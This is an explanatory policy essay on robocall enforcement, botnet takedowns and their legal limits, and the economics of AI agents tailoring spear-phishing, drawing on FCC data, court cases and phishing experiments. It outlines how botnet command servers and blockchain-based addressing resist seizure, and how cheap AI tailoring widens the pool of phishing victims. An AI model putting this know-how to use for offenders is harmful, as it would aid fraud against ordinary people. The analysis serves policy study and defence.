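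In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of numbers that telemarketers generally may not call. The agency objected to a do-not-email list because spammers would mine it for addresses. That concern matters less for phone numbers, because a robocaller's equipment can try them in sequence. According to the FTC, the registry held 258 million numbers by September 2025, and the agency received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in that financial year. Law-abiding telemarketers check the list, but scammers often ignore it.

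Scammers can also hide, because internet calling lets them choose the number that appears on the recipient's screen, which is called spoofing. People are more likely to answer a local number, and when the number is false, their complaints go to the wrong person. The Truth in Caller ID Act, which became law in December 2010, bans spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm. It still allows a domestic violence shelter, for example, to conceal its number.

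### Five billion calls about car warranties

The largest robocall operation the FCC has investigated broke both laws. Roy Cox Jr. and Aaron Michael Jones ran it through Sumco Panama and several other companies, using recorded messages about car warranties to find sales leads. The FCC counted about 5,187,677,000 calls between January and March 2021, or roughly 58 million a day. The calls went to more than 500 million phone numbers. Fierce Network's *FCC fines auto warranty robocallers nearly $300 million* reported that Cox and Jones were already under lifetime bans at the time.

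The FCC based its fine on a sample of calls instead of trying to prove five billion violations. According to Manatt's *FCC Reaches New Heights With $300M Robocall Fine*, it charged $4,500 for each of 33,333 calls and doubled the total, partly because the callers had spoofed local numbers. The $299,997,000 fine was the largest in the agency's history, but it came to 5.8 cents per call across all the calls. If every call had led to a successful $500 claim, the companies would have owed $2.6 trillion.

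| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January–March 2021 | The companies make more than five billion calls |
| July 2022 | The FCC tells phone companies to stop carrying the traffic |
| December 2022 | The FCC proposes the fine |
| August 2023 | The FCC imposes the fine |
| September 2023 | The FCC refers the unpaid fine to the Justice Department |
| 2024 | The FCC and the Justice Department collect no robocall fines all year |

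Car-warranty robocalls fell by 99% after the July 2022 blocking order. They had almost stopped a year before the FCC imposed the fine, so the fine cannot have caused the drop. The 99% figure comes from Robokiller, a call-blocking company, and covers one type of sales pitch, so some callers may have switched to another. EPIC's *FCC Proposes $300 Million Fine for Car Warranties Robocall Scam* (2023) notes that Ohio's attorney general had also taken the operation to court, so the blocking order may not have caused the whole drop.

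### The record on collecting fines

The FCC can impose a fine but cannot sue to collect it. If the caller doesn't pay, the FCC has to refer the case to the Justice Department. Between January 2018 and November 2023 it referred nine robocall cases, and the department actively pursued two of them. In 2023 the FCC imposed three robocall fines totalling $421 million, and the government collected none of it during the year. The trade site Commsrisk complained that press releases announced huge fines but hardly any punishment followed.

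Robocallers are judgment-proof in several ways. The Justice Department often cannot find them, and a large share of illegal calls, possibly most, come from abroad. Others cannot pay. In January 2024 a company that had helped place billions of illegal calls agreed to a $10 million penalty, which the government suspended because the company could not pay it. Two months later a court ordered an Idaho man to pay $9.9 million for thousands of spoofed calls. The Congressional Research Service lists that sum as recovered, but the FCC reports no collections in 2024, so he had presumably not paid by the end of the year.

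Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, asked Congress to let the agency go to court itself, but a bill to allow this failed to pass. The bill would have helped with cases that the Justice Department considers a low priority, but not with callers who cannot be found or cannot pay. The FTC has a better record. It has collected nearly $400 million in 173 Do Not Call lawsuits since 2003, or about $18 million a year, so some telemarketers can evidently be found and made to pay.

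### How a phone company signs a call

The TRACED Act of December 2019 raised the penalties for robocallers and gave the FCC four years instead of one to act against deliberate violations. It also put new duties on phone companies, which turned out to matter more. They had to start authenticating calls with a system of digital signatures called STIR/SHAKEN. Large companies had until 30 June 2021, and most smaller ones until 2022 or 2023.

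On a call that travels over internet-based networks all the way, it works like this:

1. The caller's phone company, known as the originating provider, considers what it knows about the customer and the customer's right to use the number on display.
2. It chooses one of three attestation levels and signs the call with a digital certificate that identifies the company.
3. The networks along the route pass the signature on with the call.
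4. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. Its software weighs the attestation level with other signs, such as a burst of calls from one number, and then connects the call, labels it "spam likely" or blocks it.

| Attestation level | What the signing company asserts | Typical case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full (A) | It knows the customer, and the customer may use this number | A dentist calls from the surgery's own line |
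| Partial (B) | It knows the customer but has not verified the number | An office displays a number it got from another phone company |
| Gateway (C) | It knows only where the call entered its network | A call arrives from abroad |

If a scammer displays a bank's number, an honest originating provider won't give the call full attestation, because the number doesn't belong to its customer. The call is then more likely to arrive with a warning or not at all. But the same provider can truthfully give full attestation if the scammer rents a number legitimately. Full attestation confirms the caller's right to use the number but, like a DKIM signature on an email, is no evidence that the message is honest.

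Many calls arrive without a signature. Older phone networks that don't use internet technology can't carry one, so a signed call that crosses such a network loses its signature. By early 2026 the large American carriers had installed the signing system on more than 95% of their networks, but only about 45% of all call traffic was fully signed. The system is also weaker for foreign calls, because the American company that brings them into the country, called a gateway provider, usually has no dealings with the caller. Since June 2023 the gateway provider has had to sign these calls anyway, but it can vouch only for where they entered the country.

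The system also depends on the care and honesty of whoever signs. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The caller ID displayed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with the calls. Lingo Telecom, the originating provider, gave them full attestation, vouching to every other phone company on the route that the number was genuine. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers' information more thoroughly.

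### Tracing calls and cutting off providers

Signatures also help investigators trace a call, because they identify the company that let it into the phone network. The Industry Traceback Group runs these searches, which are known as traceback. It starts with one suspicious call, which a bank may report because scammers are using its name, or which may come from an app that collects unwanted voicemails. The group asks the recipient's phone company which provider handed over the call, then asks that provider the same question, and continues until it reaches the originating provider or can trace the call no further. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for every step. Since January 2024, all providers have had to answer within 24 hours.

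In 2024 the group began 3,606 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls, about one for every 15 million robocalls Americans received. That ratio understates what tracebacks can achieve, because one traced call can expose a provider that carries millions. In 69% of completed tracebacks, the originating provider warned the caller or closed the account, down from 84% in 2023. The tracebacks involved 714 providers, 275 of them new to the group. Almost anyone can start a small internet phone company with rented servers and a virtual office, so a caller who loses one provider can find or create another.

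The FCC's strongest sanction against a provider is removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database, which it opened in 2021. Every provider must file a plan there for keeping illegal calls off its network. Other phone companies may accept calls directly only from providers in the database, so removal cuts a provider off from the US phone network. The FCC can do this without finding the provider's owners or collecting any money. It created this chokepoint by regulation, whereas the banks that handled spammers' payments became one because few others wanted the business. At first, the FCC did little to control which providers could get into the database.

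The FCC began removing providers in large numbers in 2025. It had warned 2,411 providers in December 2024 about defects in their filings. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 companies, all of which had appeared in at least one traceback. On 25 August it removed over 1,200 more because of defective filings, and these can return only with its express approval (FCC, 2025). The FCC did not say how many of this second group had carried illegal calls, and some may have been careless or inactive.

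The removals have continued on a smaller scale. On 2 September 2026 the FCC removed 14 providers that had failed to correct their filings and gave other companies two days to start blocking the removed providers' calls (FCC, 2026). In November it cut off eight more for ignoring traceback requests, which brought the total since January 2025 to over 1,400 (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*).

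Removal achieves little if the same people can return under another name. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2023) describes operators who close a company once it is under investigation, form a new one and resume calling. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database; CORES Registration System* (2026) also mentions filed plans that described no reasonable precautions. Since February 2026, a false filing has carried a base fine of $10,000, which can build up daily until the provider corrects the filing.

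In July 2026 the agency proposed new rules for the database, which by then held over 11,000 filings. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) covers stricter checks on companies entering the database, better ways to find bad actors already in it, and measures to stop removed companies from re-entering. Related proposals from April and May would require phone companies to verify their customers' identities and investigate the providers whose calls they accept. All of these are still proposals. According to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*, 49 attorneys general sent in suggestions for strengthening the database.

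### Counting the calls

Americans received about 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or roughly 13 each, according to YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app and publishes the most widely quoted monthly estimates. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports YouMail totals of about 50 to 55 billion a year from 2021 to 2025. Call authentication became compulsory for large companies in 2021.

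| Month | Robocalls (billions) |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | 4.7 |
| April 2025 | 5.0 |
| October 2025 | 3.8 |
| April 2026 | 4.2 |
| July 2026 | 4.35 |

The number of calls fell for several months in 2025, but the fall began after April, well before the August removals. The total for the 12 months to July 2026 was 48.7 billion, which ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports was the lowest for any 12-month period since September 2022. The improvement was modest, and monthly calls were rising again by July 2026, partly reversing the earlier fall.

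If the FCC and YouMail count calls in a comparable way, the Sumco operation alone made nearly two-fifths of all American robocalls in early 2021. Blocking then almost eliminated car-warranty calls, yet the annual total stayed in the same range, so other calls must have taken their place. But the counts may not be comparable, because the FCC's figure could include calls that never reached a phone.

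Nobody publishes a reliable count of illegal robocalls, and total volume is a poor measure of them. YouMail classed 2.13 billion of the 4.35 billion calls in July 2026 as telemarketing or suspected scams, and most of the rest were reminders and notifications. Even the first group includes lawful calls, since telemarketers may call people who have agreed to it. People can agree without fully realising it, because one online form can give consent to calls from a long list of sellers. The FCC tried to require separate consent for each seller, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in January 2025.

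Complaints to the FCC are closer to the harm, though one complaint can appear in more than one column here.

| Year | Automated or recorded calls, and junk faxes | Calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry | Misleading caller ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 100,104 | 146,730 | 38,397 |
| 2019 | 58,797 | 106,698 | 70,866 |
| 2020 | 38,657 | 92,043 | 53,763 |
| 2021 | 46,189 | 97,677 | 57,075 |
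| 2022 | 39,436 | 70,753 | 39,744 |
| 2023 | 31,042 | 57,917 | 31,594 |
| 2024 | 33,137 | 73,028 | 29,180 |

Complaints about automated calls fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2024, but nearly all of that fall came before 2021, so call authentication can't explain it. Authentication is a much better fit for the timing of the fall in complaints about misleading caller ID, which dropped by almost half between 2021 and 2024 as more companies began signing calls. People may also have given up complaining or stopped answering unknown numbers.

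### Texts, live callers and real numbers

After five years of call signing and more than 1,400 removals, Americans still receive over four billion robocalls a month, about half of them unwanted. The measures may have failed, or they may have worked on the methods they targeted and scammers moved to different ones.

Decent evidence supports the second reading. The FCC reported in 2023 that illegal callers were buying real numbers instead of spoofing, and changing them often to avoid blocks. Tracebacks of live calls, in which a person does the talking, rose from 607 in 2023 to 1,408 in 2024, although the traceback group had widened its search for them. Text messages grew fastest. Robokiller estimated that automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. The signing system and the database cover only voice calls, so a scammer who switches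 to texts avoids both.

If scammers changed methods, victims may be no better off. Americans reported losing over $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, and those scams most often reached them by automated text. The evidence suggests that the measures made spoofed calls less attractive to scammers and ended at least one enormous campaign, but nobody has shown that they reduced the total harm. Congress plainly knew about the problem when it passed the Truth in Caller ID Act, and the car-warranty calls were blocked about eleven and a half years later, so the adaptation lag was at least that long.

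Robocalls have also harmed lawful callers. When robocallers change numbers often, blocking software treats any new number as possible spam, including one that a clinic has just started using. The clinic's calls may then be labeled as spam, and patients may miss their reminders. Many people no longer trust calls even from businesses they use.

### AI-generated voices

In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that the 1991 Act's restrictions on "artificial" voices cover voices generated by AI. Callers who use an AI voice therefore need consent, as they would for a recording, and must identify themselves at the start of the message. State attorneys general and recipients can sue callers who break these rules.

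The ruling settled a legal question but did not make callers easier to trace or fine. Steve Kramer, who was behind the New Hampshire calls, had paid $150 for the fake recording. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024 and, when he didn't pay, referred the case to the Justice Department that December. Call signing does not help detect AI voices, because it covers only a call's number and route.

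The law's reach is also somewhat uncertain. The Congressional Research Service says that a scam using a cloned voice is not legally a robocall unless the caller also uses an autodialer, but the FCC describes the Act as covering calls that use either an artificial voice or an autodialer. A pending House bill would require callers to disclose AI at the start of a robocall and would double the maximum penalties for using it to impersonate someone. The doubled fines may also go unpaid unless collection improves.

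The FCC has also noticed AI robocalls that imitate a real conversation. A recorded message can reach millions of people, but a scammer usually needs a person to talk to those who respond. Software that can handle the conversation removes much of that need.

### A bond for phone companies

A Senate bill would require each phone company to post a $100,000 bond before it carries calls. The House version would let the FCC demand a bond of up to that amount if it considers one necessary. A Senate committee has sent the Senate bill to the full chamber, but both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

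A bond is an insurer's promise to pay if the provider breaks the rules. If the provider lets scam calls through, the money can go to the victims. The insurer therefore has a reason to investigate the provider before issuing the bond and to refuse one that looks like a front for robocallers. This resembles Shavell's remedy for people who cannot pay for the harm they cause, which is to involve a solvent party in advance.

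The bond would deter more if the FCC acts quickly. Suppose a dishonest provider ultimately bears the full $100,000. If the FCC cuts the provider off after 10 million calls, the bond adds one cent to the cost of each call, at least ten times the phone charge for a six-second call. If the provider carries a billion calls first, the bond adds only a hundredth of a cent. A bond would make it much more expensive to keep forming new companies if traceback and removal are fast.

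The bond would cost honest providers money too. A large carrier could easily afford a $100,000 bond, but a small one might struggle to find an insurer. The Congressional Research Service warns that small companies might have to pay for the bond with money they need for network upgrades, including those that would let them sign their calls.

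## Botnets

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices running malware that lets an operator control them remotely, usually without their owners noticing. The operator uses equipment and internet connections that other people pay for, whereas a robocaller has to buy phone service. Operators have used botnets to send spam, steal bank passwords and hide where other crimes come from. Many also use them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of devices send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its real users. One person can therefore harm many targets, as well as the owners of all the hijacked devices.

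### How one person controls a million devices

The operator usually gives orders through a command server, a computer that the infected devices contact for instructions. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes how this worked in Aisuru, one of the largest botnets on record.

1. The malware on a device looks up a domain name that the operator controls. A text record attached to the name holds the command server's current address in scrambled form.
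2. The device connects to that address, receives an encryption key and sends the server some details about itself.
3. It keeps the connection open and waits.
4. The operator sends an attack command that sets the type of attack, the targets and the duration. Every device that receives the command starts sending traffic.

The security company Bitsight recorded 66,596 Aisuru attack commands over about four months, and 98% of them were for 60-second attacks, though the operators often chained several together. Police cannot respond to a complaint within a minute, so targets rely on automatic filtering to survive an attack.

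The devices stay infected after police arrest the operator. The malware keeps looking up the same domain name to get commands, so an accomplice with the right passwords can take over. Seizing the command server may cut the devices off only until the operator sets up a new one, as happened after McColo was disconnected. Removing the malware from the devices works better, but the devices are in millions of homes and belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

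Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server to seize, because the infected devices pass instructions to one another. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes the long life of the Sality botnet to this design. Police and security companies shut it down in September 2026. It wasn't especially big, with a little over 15,000 devices according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*.

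### Ninety-four districts

American search warrants were poorly suited to any of this. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge could normally authorise a search only within the judge's own district. That is enough for searching a burglar's house, but an infected network can cover the whole country. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) quotes the Justice Department's 2013 complaint that a large botnet investigation would probably need action in all 94 federal districts. The department considered coordinating 94 warrants at once practically impossible. Searching one district at a time would have warned the operator, who could then have moved the remaining devices to a new server.

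Microsoft and the Justice Department had already found partial ways around the problem in the civil courts.

### Microsoft's civil orders

In 2010 Microsoft began asking courts for civil orders against botnets, starting with Waledac. *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021) counts more than a dozen such cases. Microsoft sues the unknown operators, on grounds that range from hacking to trademark infringement, and asks for a temporary restraining order. The operators are unlikely to obey, so the order also gives instructions to the companies that host their command servers.

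In 2020, Microsoft went to court over Trickbot, a botnet in which it had identified about 61,000 devices. The court ordered data centres and hosting companies in six states to disable the servers on Microsoft's list. If the operators moved to other servers, Microsoft could send those companies new addresses to block. A single order could disrupt an entire botnet before anyone had identified the people running it.

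Nobody argues the other side when a judge considers one of these requests. Lubin and Marinotti object that judges rarely have the technical knowledge to check Microsoft's list. They also object to the use of temporary orders, which courts developed to preserve the parties' positions until a trial. Microsoft gets what it wants from the temporary order and has little interest in a trial.

Shutting down a botnet can harm bystanders. In 2014 Microsoft acted against a botnet of 18,000 devices and disabled nearly 5 million innocent subdomains (web addresses that share a parent domain), about 280 for every infected device. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted by Lubin and Marinotti, this happened because the court order prevented the company that ran the addresses from receiving notice. A party that obtains such an order must post a bond to compensate anyone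 it wrongly harms. Courts set the bonds in Microsoft's cases between $50,000 and $250,000, so even the largest would have covered about five cents per subdomain.

Defenders of secrecy usually argue that a warning would give the operators time to move. This is a good reason not to warn the operators, but a weaker one for excluding the hosting companies. Lubin and Marinotti suggest letting those companies take part on behalf of their customers and appointing independent experts to advise the judge. A host that profits from criminal customers might pass the warning on, so a court would probably have to decide which hosts to trust.

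### Coreflood and the hundred-computer proposal

The FBI's operation against Coreflood in 2011 was the US government's first attempt to take down a botnet. Coreflood stole online banking details, so prosecutors could use a federal law that lets courts issue injunctions against continuing fraud. The FBI also gave internet providers the addresses of infected machines, and the providers alerted their customers and supplied tools to remove the malware. Edgar (2024) reports in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* that the number of infected machines in the US fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000.

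That is a drop of roughly seven-eighths. The FBI didn't have to examine hundreds of thousands of computers one by one, because each provider could match the addresses to its own customers. Edgar, who teaches cybersecurity law, nevertheless takes the remaining machines as evidence that voluntary clean-up has limits. Some owners will ignore a warning, and the machines that stay infected can be enough for a botnet to re-form.

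In 2014 the Justice Department used its injunction powers again, this time against Gameover Zeus, a botnet that had cost American victims an estimated $100 million or more. A court ordered companies that manage domain names to redirect traffic from the infected computers to a substitute server. But these powers cover only certain frauds and illegal wiretapping, so they may not apply to an operator who uses a botnet for DDoS attacks.

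In *Assuring Authority for Courts to Shut Down Botnets*, Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, set out the Obama administration's proposal to let courts issue injunctions against hacking that affected 100 or more computers. She argued that existing safeguards would be enough. The government would have to show that it was likely to win its lawsuit, anyone bound by the order could ask the court to change or cancel it, and defendants would have a right to a hearing before the order became permanent. But a temporary order can disable a botnet within days, so any harm to bystanders may already have happened by the time of the hearing.

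Congress did not adopt the proposal. Senators included it in the International Cybercrime Prevention Act, which they had introduced five times by 2021 in roughly the same words. The 2021 version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. In May 2024, the Congressional Research Service still described the power as something Congress could consider.

### One warrant for the whole country

The change to search warrants fared better, partly because it went through the federal courts' rule-making process and didn't need a vote in Congress. It took effect in 2016, three years after the Justice Department proposed it. Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B), one judge can authorise remote searches of computers anywhere in the country if two conditions hold:

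- The investigation concerns a violation of the part of the federal hacking law that deals with damage to computers.
- The damaged computers are in five or more districts.

Prosecutors used the new rule against Kelihos, a peer-to-peer botnet of tens of thousands of computers. The FBI fed false routing information into the network so that the infected computers communicated only with a server the FBI controlled, which security researchers call a sinkhole. The Justice Department attributed another botnet, Cyclops Blink, to Russian military intelligence. The FBI disabled the smaller group of hijacked devices that served as its command servers and left the thousands of other infected devices alone.

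Other operations went further and deleted malware from the victims' own equipment. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI remove backdoors that hackers had left on private email servers. Microsoft had published a fix for the underlying flaw, but many owners hadn't installed it. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed the KV botnet's malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers by sending it a command to delete itself. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, was using the botnet to hide its traffic. Two weeks later the department announced a similar operation against a botnet used by Russian military intelligence.

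These clean-ups removed the malware but probably helped only for a limited time. The KV botnet was worldwide, and the FBI cleaned only the American routers. Those routers were too old to receive security updates, so they still had the weakness that had let the hackers in. *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another botnet linked to Volt Typhoon had doubled to 1,500 devices by June 2026, most of them in the US. The Russian botnet had run on malware called Moobot, and *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes a server with records of active Moobot attacks. Neither report establishes that hackers had reinfected the cleaned routers.

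### Searching innocent people's devices

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and requires warrants to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. Edgar argues that the botnet warrants have little in common with traditional ones. Their purpose is to fix a security problem rather than to gather evidence for a prosecution. They also apply to victims' devices, and neither the judge nor the FBI knows where all those devices are or who owns them.

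The government replies that its warrants are specific enough because they identify the exact code to delete and cover only devices infected with it. It also treats the malware as property used in a crime, which officers with a warrant can seize. Edgar doesn't try to settle the constitutional question, and he acknowledges that the clean-ups have apparently done no harm. He is more worried that if the government's theory lets officials delete code from innocent people's devices because criminals use it, they might one day delete file-sharing programs, or encryption software if Congress outlawed it.

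The present rule offers some protection against that because it applies only to damaged computers, and a program that people chose to install would not normally count as damage. But the courts' rule-makers could widen the rule again, as they did in 2016. Lubin and Marinotti think the government has already stretched the rule, whose text allows officers to search, seize and copy data. They call its use for mass remote clean-up a dramatic expansion, and ask what happens if the FBI damages a computer while removing the malware.

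Owners may not find out about the search until weeks later, or at all. In an ordinary search, officers give the owner a copy of the warrant. For remote searches, Rule 41 requires only reasonable efforts to deliver one, and the FBI has met this requirement by posting notices on its website and asking internet providers to contact customers. In the Volt Typhoon case, the court allowed notice to be delayed by up to 60 days. Prosecutors say immediate notice would tip off the operators, who could destroy evidence or change their methods. That justifies a delay, but not weak notice afterwards. Someone who never hears about the search cannot challenge it and has no particular reason to replace the vulnerable router.

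Edgar wants Congress to write a separate law for these operations. The law would let the government remove malware from hijacked devices as long as it copied no other data and didn't interfere with the devices' normal functions. Courts could take independent technical advice beforehand, and the government would have to report on the results. The FBI could still do roughly what it did in 2024, but with closer supervision.

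### The seizures of March 2026

According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the Aisuru botnet emerged in late 2024 and was breaking records for DDoS attacks by mid-2025. Yoachimik and Pacheco estimated in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* that it had infected between 1 and 4 million devices. In October 2025 it was used to help launch Kimwolf, a variant that could infect devices behind a home router's protection. Kimwolf had spread to more than 2 million devices by January 2026.

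Private companies acted first. According to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026), the network company Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 of the two botnets' command servers over about four months. On 2 January the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf was exploiting, which slowed the botnet's spread somewhat. Other botnets then copied Kimwolf's methods and competed for the same devices.

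On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to four botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports that the botnets had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly routers, webcams and video recorders. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second. An attack of 0.0001 terabits per second can overwhelm an ordinary website.

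| Botnet | Attack commands alleged |
| --- | --- |
| Aisuru | More than 200,000 |
| JackSkid | More than 90,000 |
| KimWolf | More than 25,000 |
| Mossad | More than 1,000 |

The action came roughly 16 months after Aisuru appeared and about nine months after the botnet's record attacks made the danger clear. The American warrants targeted the operators' infrastructure, which avoided most of the objections to searching victims' devices but left the malware on those devices.

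In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of running Kimwolf. He faced charges in Canada and the US, and CyberScoop reported that he could get up to ten years in an American prison if convicted. KrebsOnSecurity's sources identified the other main suspect as a 15-year-old in Germany. If the allegations are true, a very small group controlled millions of devices.

It isn't clear how many separate operations the authorities had hit. Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* links the four botnets to a fifth, Cecilio, which the seizures did not cover. Nokia's researchers found the same unusual change to an encryption method in two botnets that had seemed unrelated, and the same sequence of 15 port numbers in two botnets' settings. They concluded that the botnets were working together, though Cecilio's connection was looser.

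### Regrowth

Before the seizures, Aisuru's operators issued an average of 1,559 attack commands a day. Bitsight saw the number fall to zero overnight. The operators tried more than a hundred new server addresses within a week, but Bitsight recorded no more commands until 15 April. Aisuru then averaged 521 commands a day, a third of its former rate, with repeated outages. Bitsight lost its own connection to the botnet during the gap, so it may have missed some attacks.

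The number of very large attacks across the internet followed a different trend. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites from DDoS attacks, counted attacks above one terabit per second on its own network.

| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
| --- | --- |
| January–March | 130 |
| April–June | 805 |
| July–September | 251 |

In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare says the March seizures may explain why the number of large attacks fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. The seizures are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because large attacks rose sixfold in the quarter right after them, and the third-quarter figure was still almost twice that of the first quarter. Attackers were also making more use of reflection, which tricks other people's servers into flooding the target and needs fewer hijacked devices.

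Smaller attacks increased as well. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-level attacks of all sizes in the third quarter, three times as many as a year earlier, and found new botnet variants in circulation. Much of this activity resembled the work of DDoS-for-hire services, which Nokia says will attack a target for as little as a few dollars. These services allow many people to become offenders with only a payment and a target. A 21-country police operation targeted more than 75,000 of their customers in the first half of 2026. Cloudflare thinks the operation may have contributed to a decline in attacks after April, but any such effect had worn off by the third quarter.

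The March seizures therefore did lasting damage to Aisuru, but nobody has shown that they reduced DDoS attacks overall. They also gave operators a reason to build control systems that are harder to seize. After the seizures, the company that had registered Aisuru's main domain name suspended it. In late June, Bitsight found the operators using infected devices to install new software on other equipment in the same homes so they could rent out the owners' internet connections. This software gets its command servers' addresses from a record on the Ethereum blockchain, a public database copied across thousands of computers. Only the holder of the private key can change that record, so a domain company cannot suspend it.

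Some devices are infected before anyone buys them. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Google announced on 2 November 2026 that it and several partners had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes that came with malware already installed. Brenner argued for holding careless owners responsible on the assumption that they could have taken precautions, but the buyer of such a box could reasonably be expected to do little. The manufacturer and the shop are better placed to prevent the harm. The Congressional Research Service lists minimum security standards for new internet-connected devices among the options open to Congress. Those standards would not apply to the boxes and routers already in people's homes, which may stay in use for years.

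## What one operator can do with many AI agents

Spam, robocalls and botnets let one person reach millions of people, but only by treating them all alike. The operators of the Storm botnet knew nothing about the people they were emailing, and a robocaller usually needs staff to talk to anyone who responds. AI agents can do some of the work that a person used to do for each victim. How much this matters depends on how much the need for that work was limiting offenders.

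### Cheap attacks on many people, costly attacks on few

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) tries to explain why most internet users escape harm even when they neglect basic precautions. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, sorts attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. A scalable attack, such as a spam campaign, costs hardly any more when the number of targets doubles. The cost of a non-scalable attack doubles too, because each target takes effort. In spear phishing, for example, the attacker researches the recipient and writes a message to suit.

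Herley uses figures from Storm's pharmacy campaign, which would have earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, that sum paid for about 350 million emails. An attacker who spends an hour on each target, valued at the US minimum wage, reaches 386 people for the same money. Targeting doesn't raise the success rate enough to make up for this. In an experiment Herley cites, generic phishing succeeded with 16% of recipients and targeted phishing with 72%, a 4.5-fold improvement, but the targeted attacker reaches 900,000 times fewer people.

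Anyone who tailors attacks by hand therefore has to pick from the few victims worth far more than average. By Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Everyone else is partly protected because attacking them would earn a criminal too little to justify an hour's work.

Rich victims are also hard to pick out. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 would be a profitable target and that an attacker must succeed once in 20 attempts to cover costs. The attacker then needs a visible feature, such as a job title or postcode, that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Few features are that informative. For comparison, Herley's figures for mammograms imply that a positive result is about 14 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

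### When computing cost sets the limit

Suppose an AI agent can research a target and write a tailored message for 10 cents of computing, and that one tailored attempt in 100 produces a victim, whether a person or an agent makes the attempt. Both figures are illustrative. The first row below uses the Storm campaign's 28 sales.

| What $2,800 buys | Cost per target | Attempts | Victims (or sales) | Takings per victim needed to break even |
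| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical emails | $0.000008 | 350,000,000 | 28 | $100 |
| One hour of a person's time per target | $7.25 | 386 | 4 | $725 |
| An AI agent for each target | $0.10 | 28,000 | 280 | $10 |

The agent produces about 70 times as many victims as the person for the same money. The last column may matter more, because someone who could lose only $50 was not worth a tailored attack at $725 but is worth one at $10. Targets also become easier to find. In Herley's example, the same fall in cost makes one success in 1,450 attempts enough, so the telltale feature needs to be only about seven times as common among profitable targets as among unprofitable ones, which is a less demanding test than a mammogram.

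A person working alone is limited by time as well as money. Tailoring 28,000 messages at an hour each would take 14 years of full-time work. A fleet of 200 agents that spend ten minutes on each message would finish in about a day. Checking every message for two minutes would take the operator more than five months of full-time work, so the operator gets the full increase in throughput only by not reviewing individual messages.

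Tailoring still doesn't suit every scheme. Herley calculated that for a campaign like Storm's, personalising each email would pay only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost. At 10 cents, an agent is 5,000 times too expensive for selling pills to strangers. The calculation suggests that tailored schemes will grow among people who have too little money to interest a human con artist but enough to justify more than a generic email.

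### Messages and break-ins tailored to each target

Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that an agent can tailor messages as well as a person can. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many in each clicked a link.

| Who produced the email | Share who clicked |
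| --- | --- |
| Control group: generic phishing | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

The automated system searched for public information about each participant and wrote the email itself, much faster than the experts did. With about 25 people per group, chance alone could move a 54% click rate by nearly 20 points in either direction. The gap between tailored and generic emails is too large to be due to chance, but AI and the experts could still differ considerably despite their similar results. Several more steps must also follow a click before the recipient loses anything.

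Later evidence is limited. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) compared personalised text messages written by GPT-4 and by people, but it was a pilot with 25 targets. In 2025 the news agency Reuters and Fred Heiding, who had led the email experiment, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. They used nine emails across the whole group instead of tailoring one to each volunteer, and the click rate was close to the 12% for generic phishing. This suggests that tailoring raises the click rate, and that AI helps by letting an operator tailor messages with little effort.

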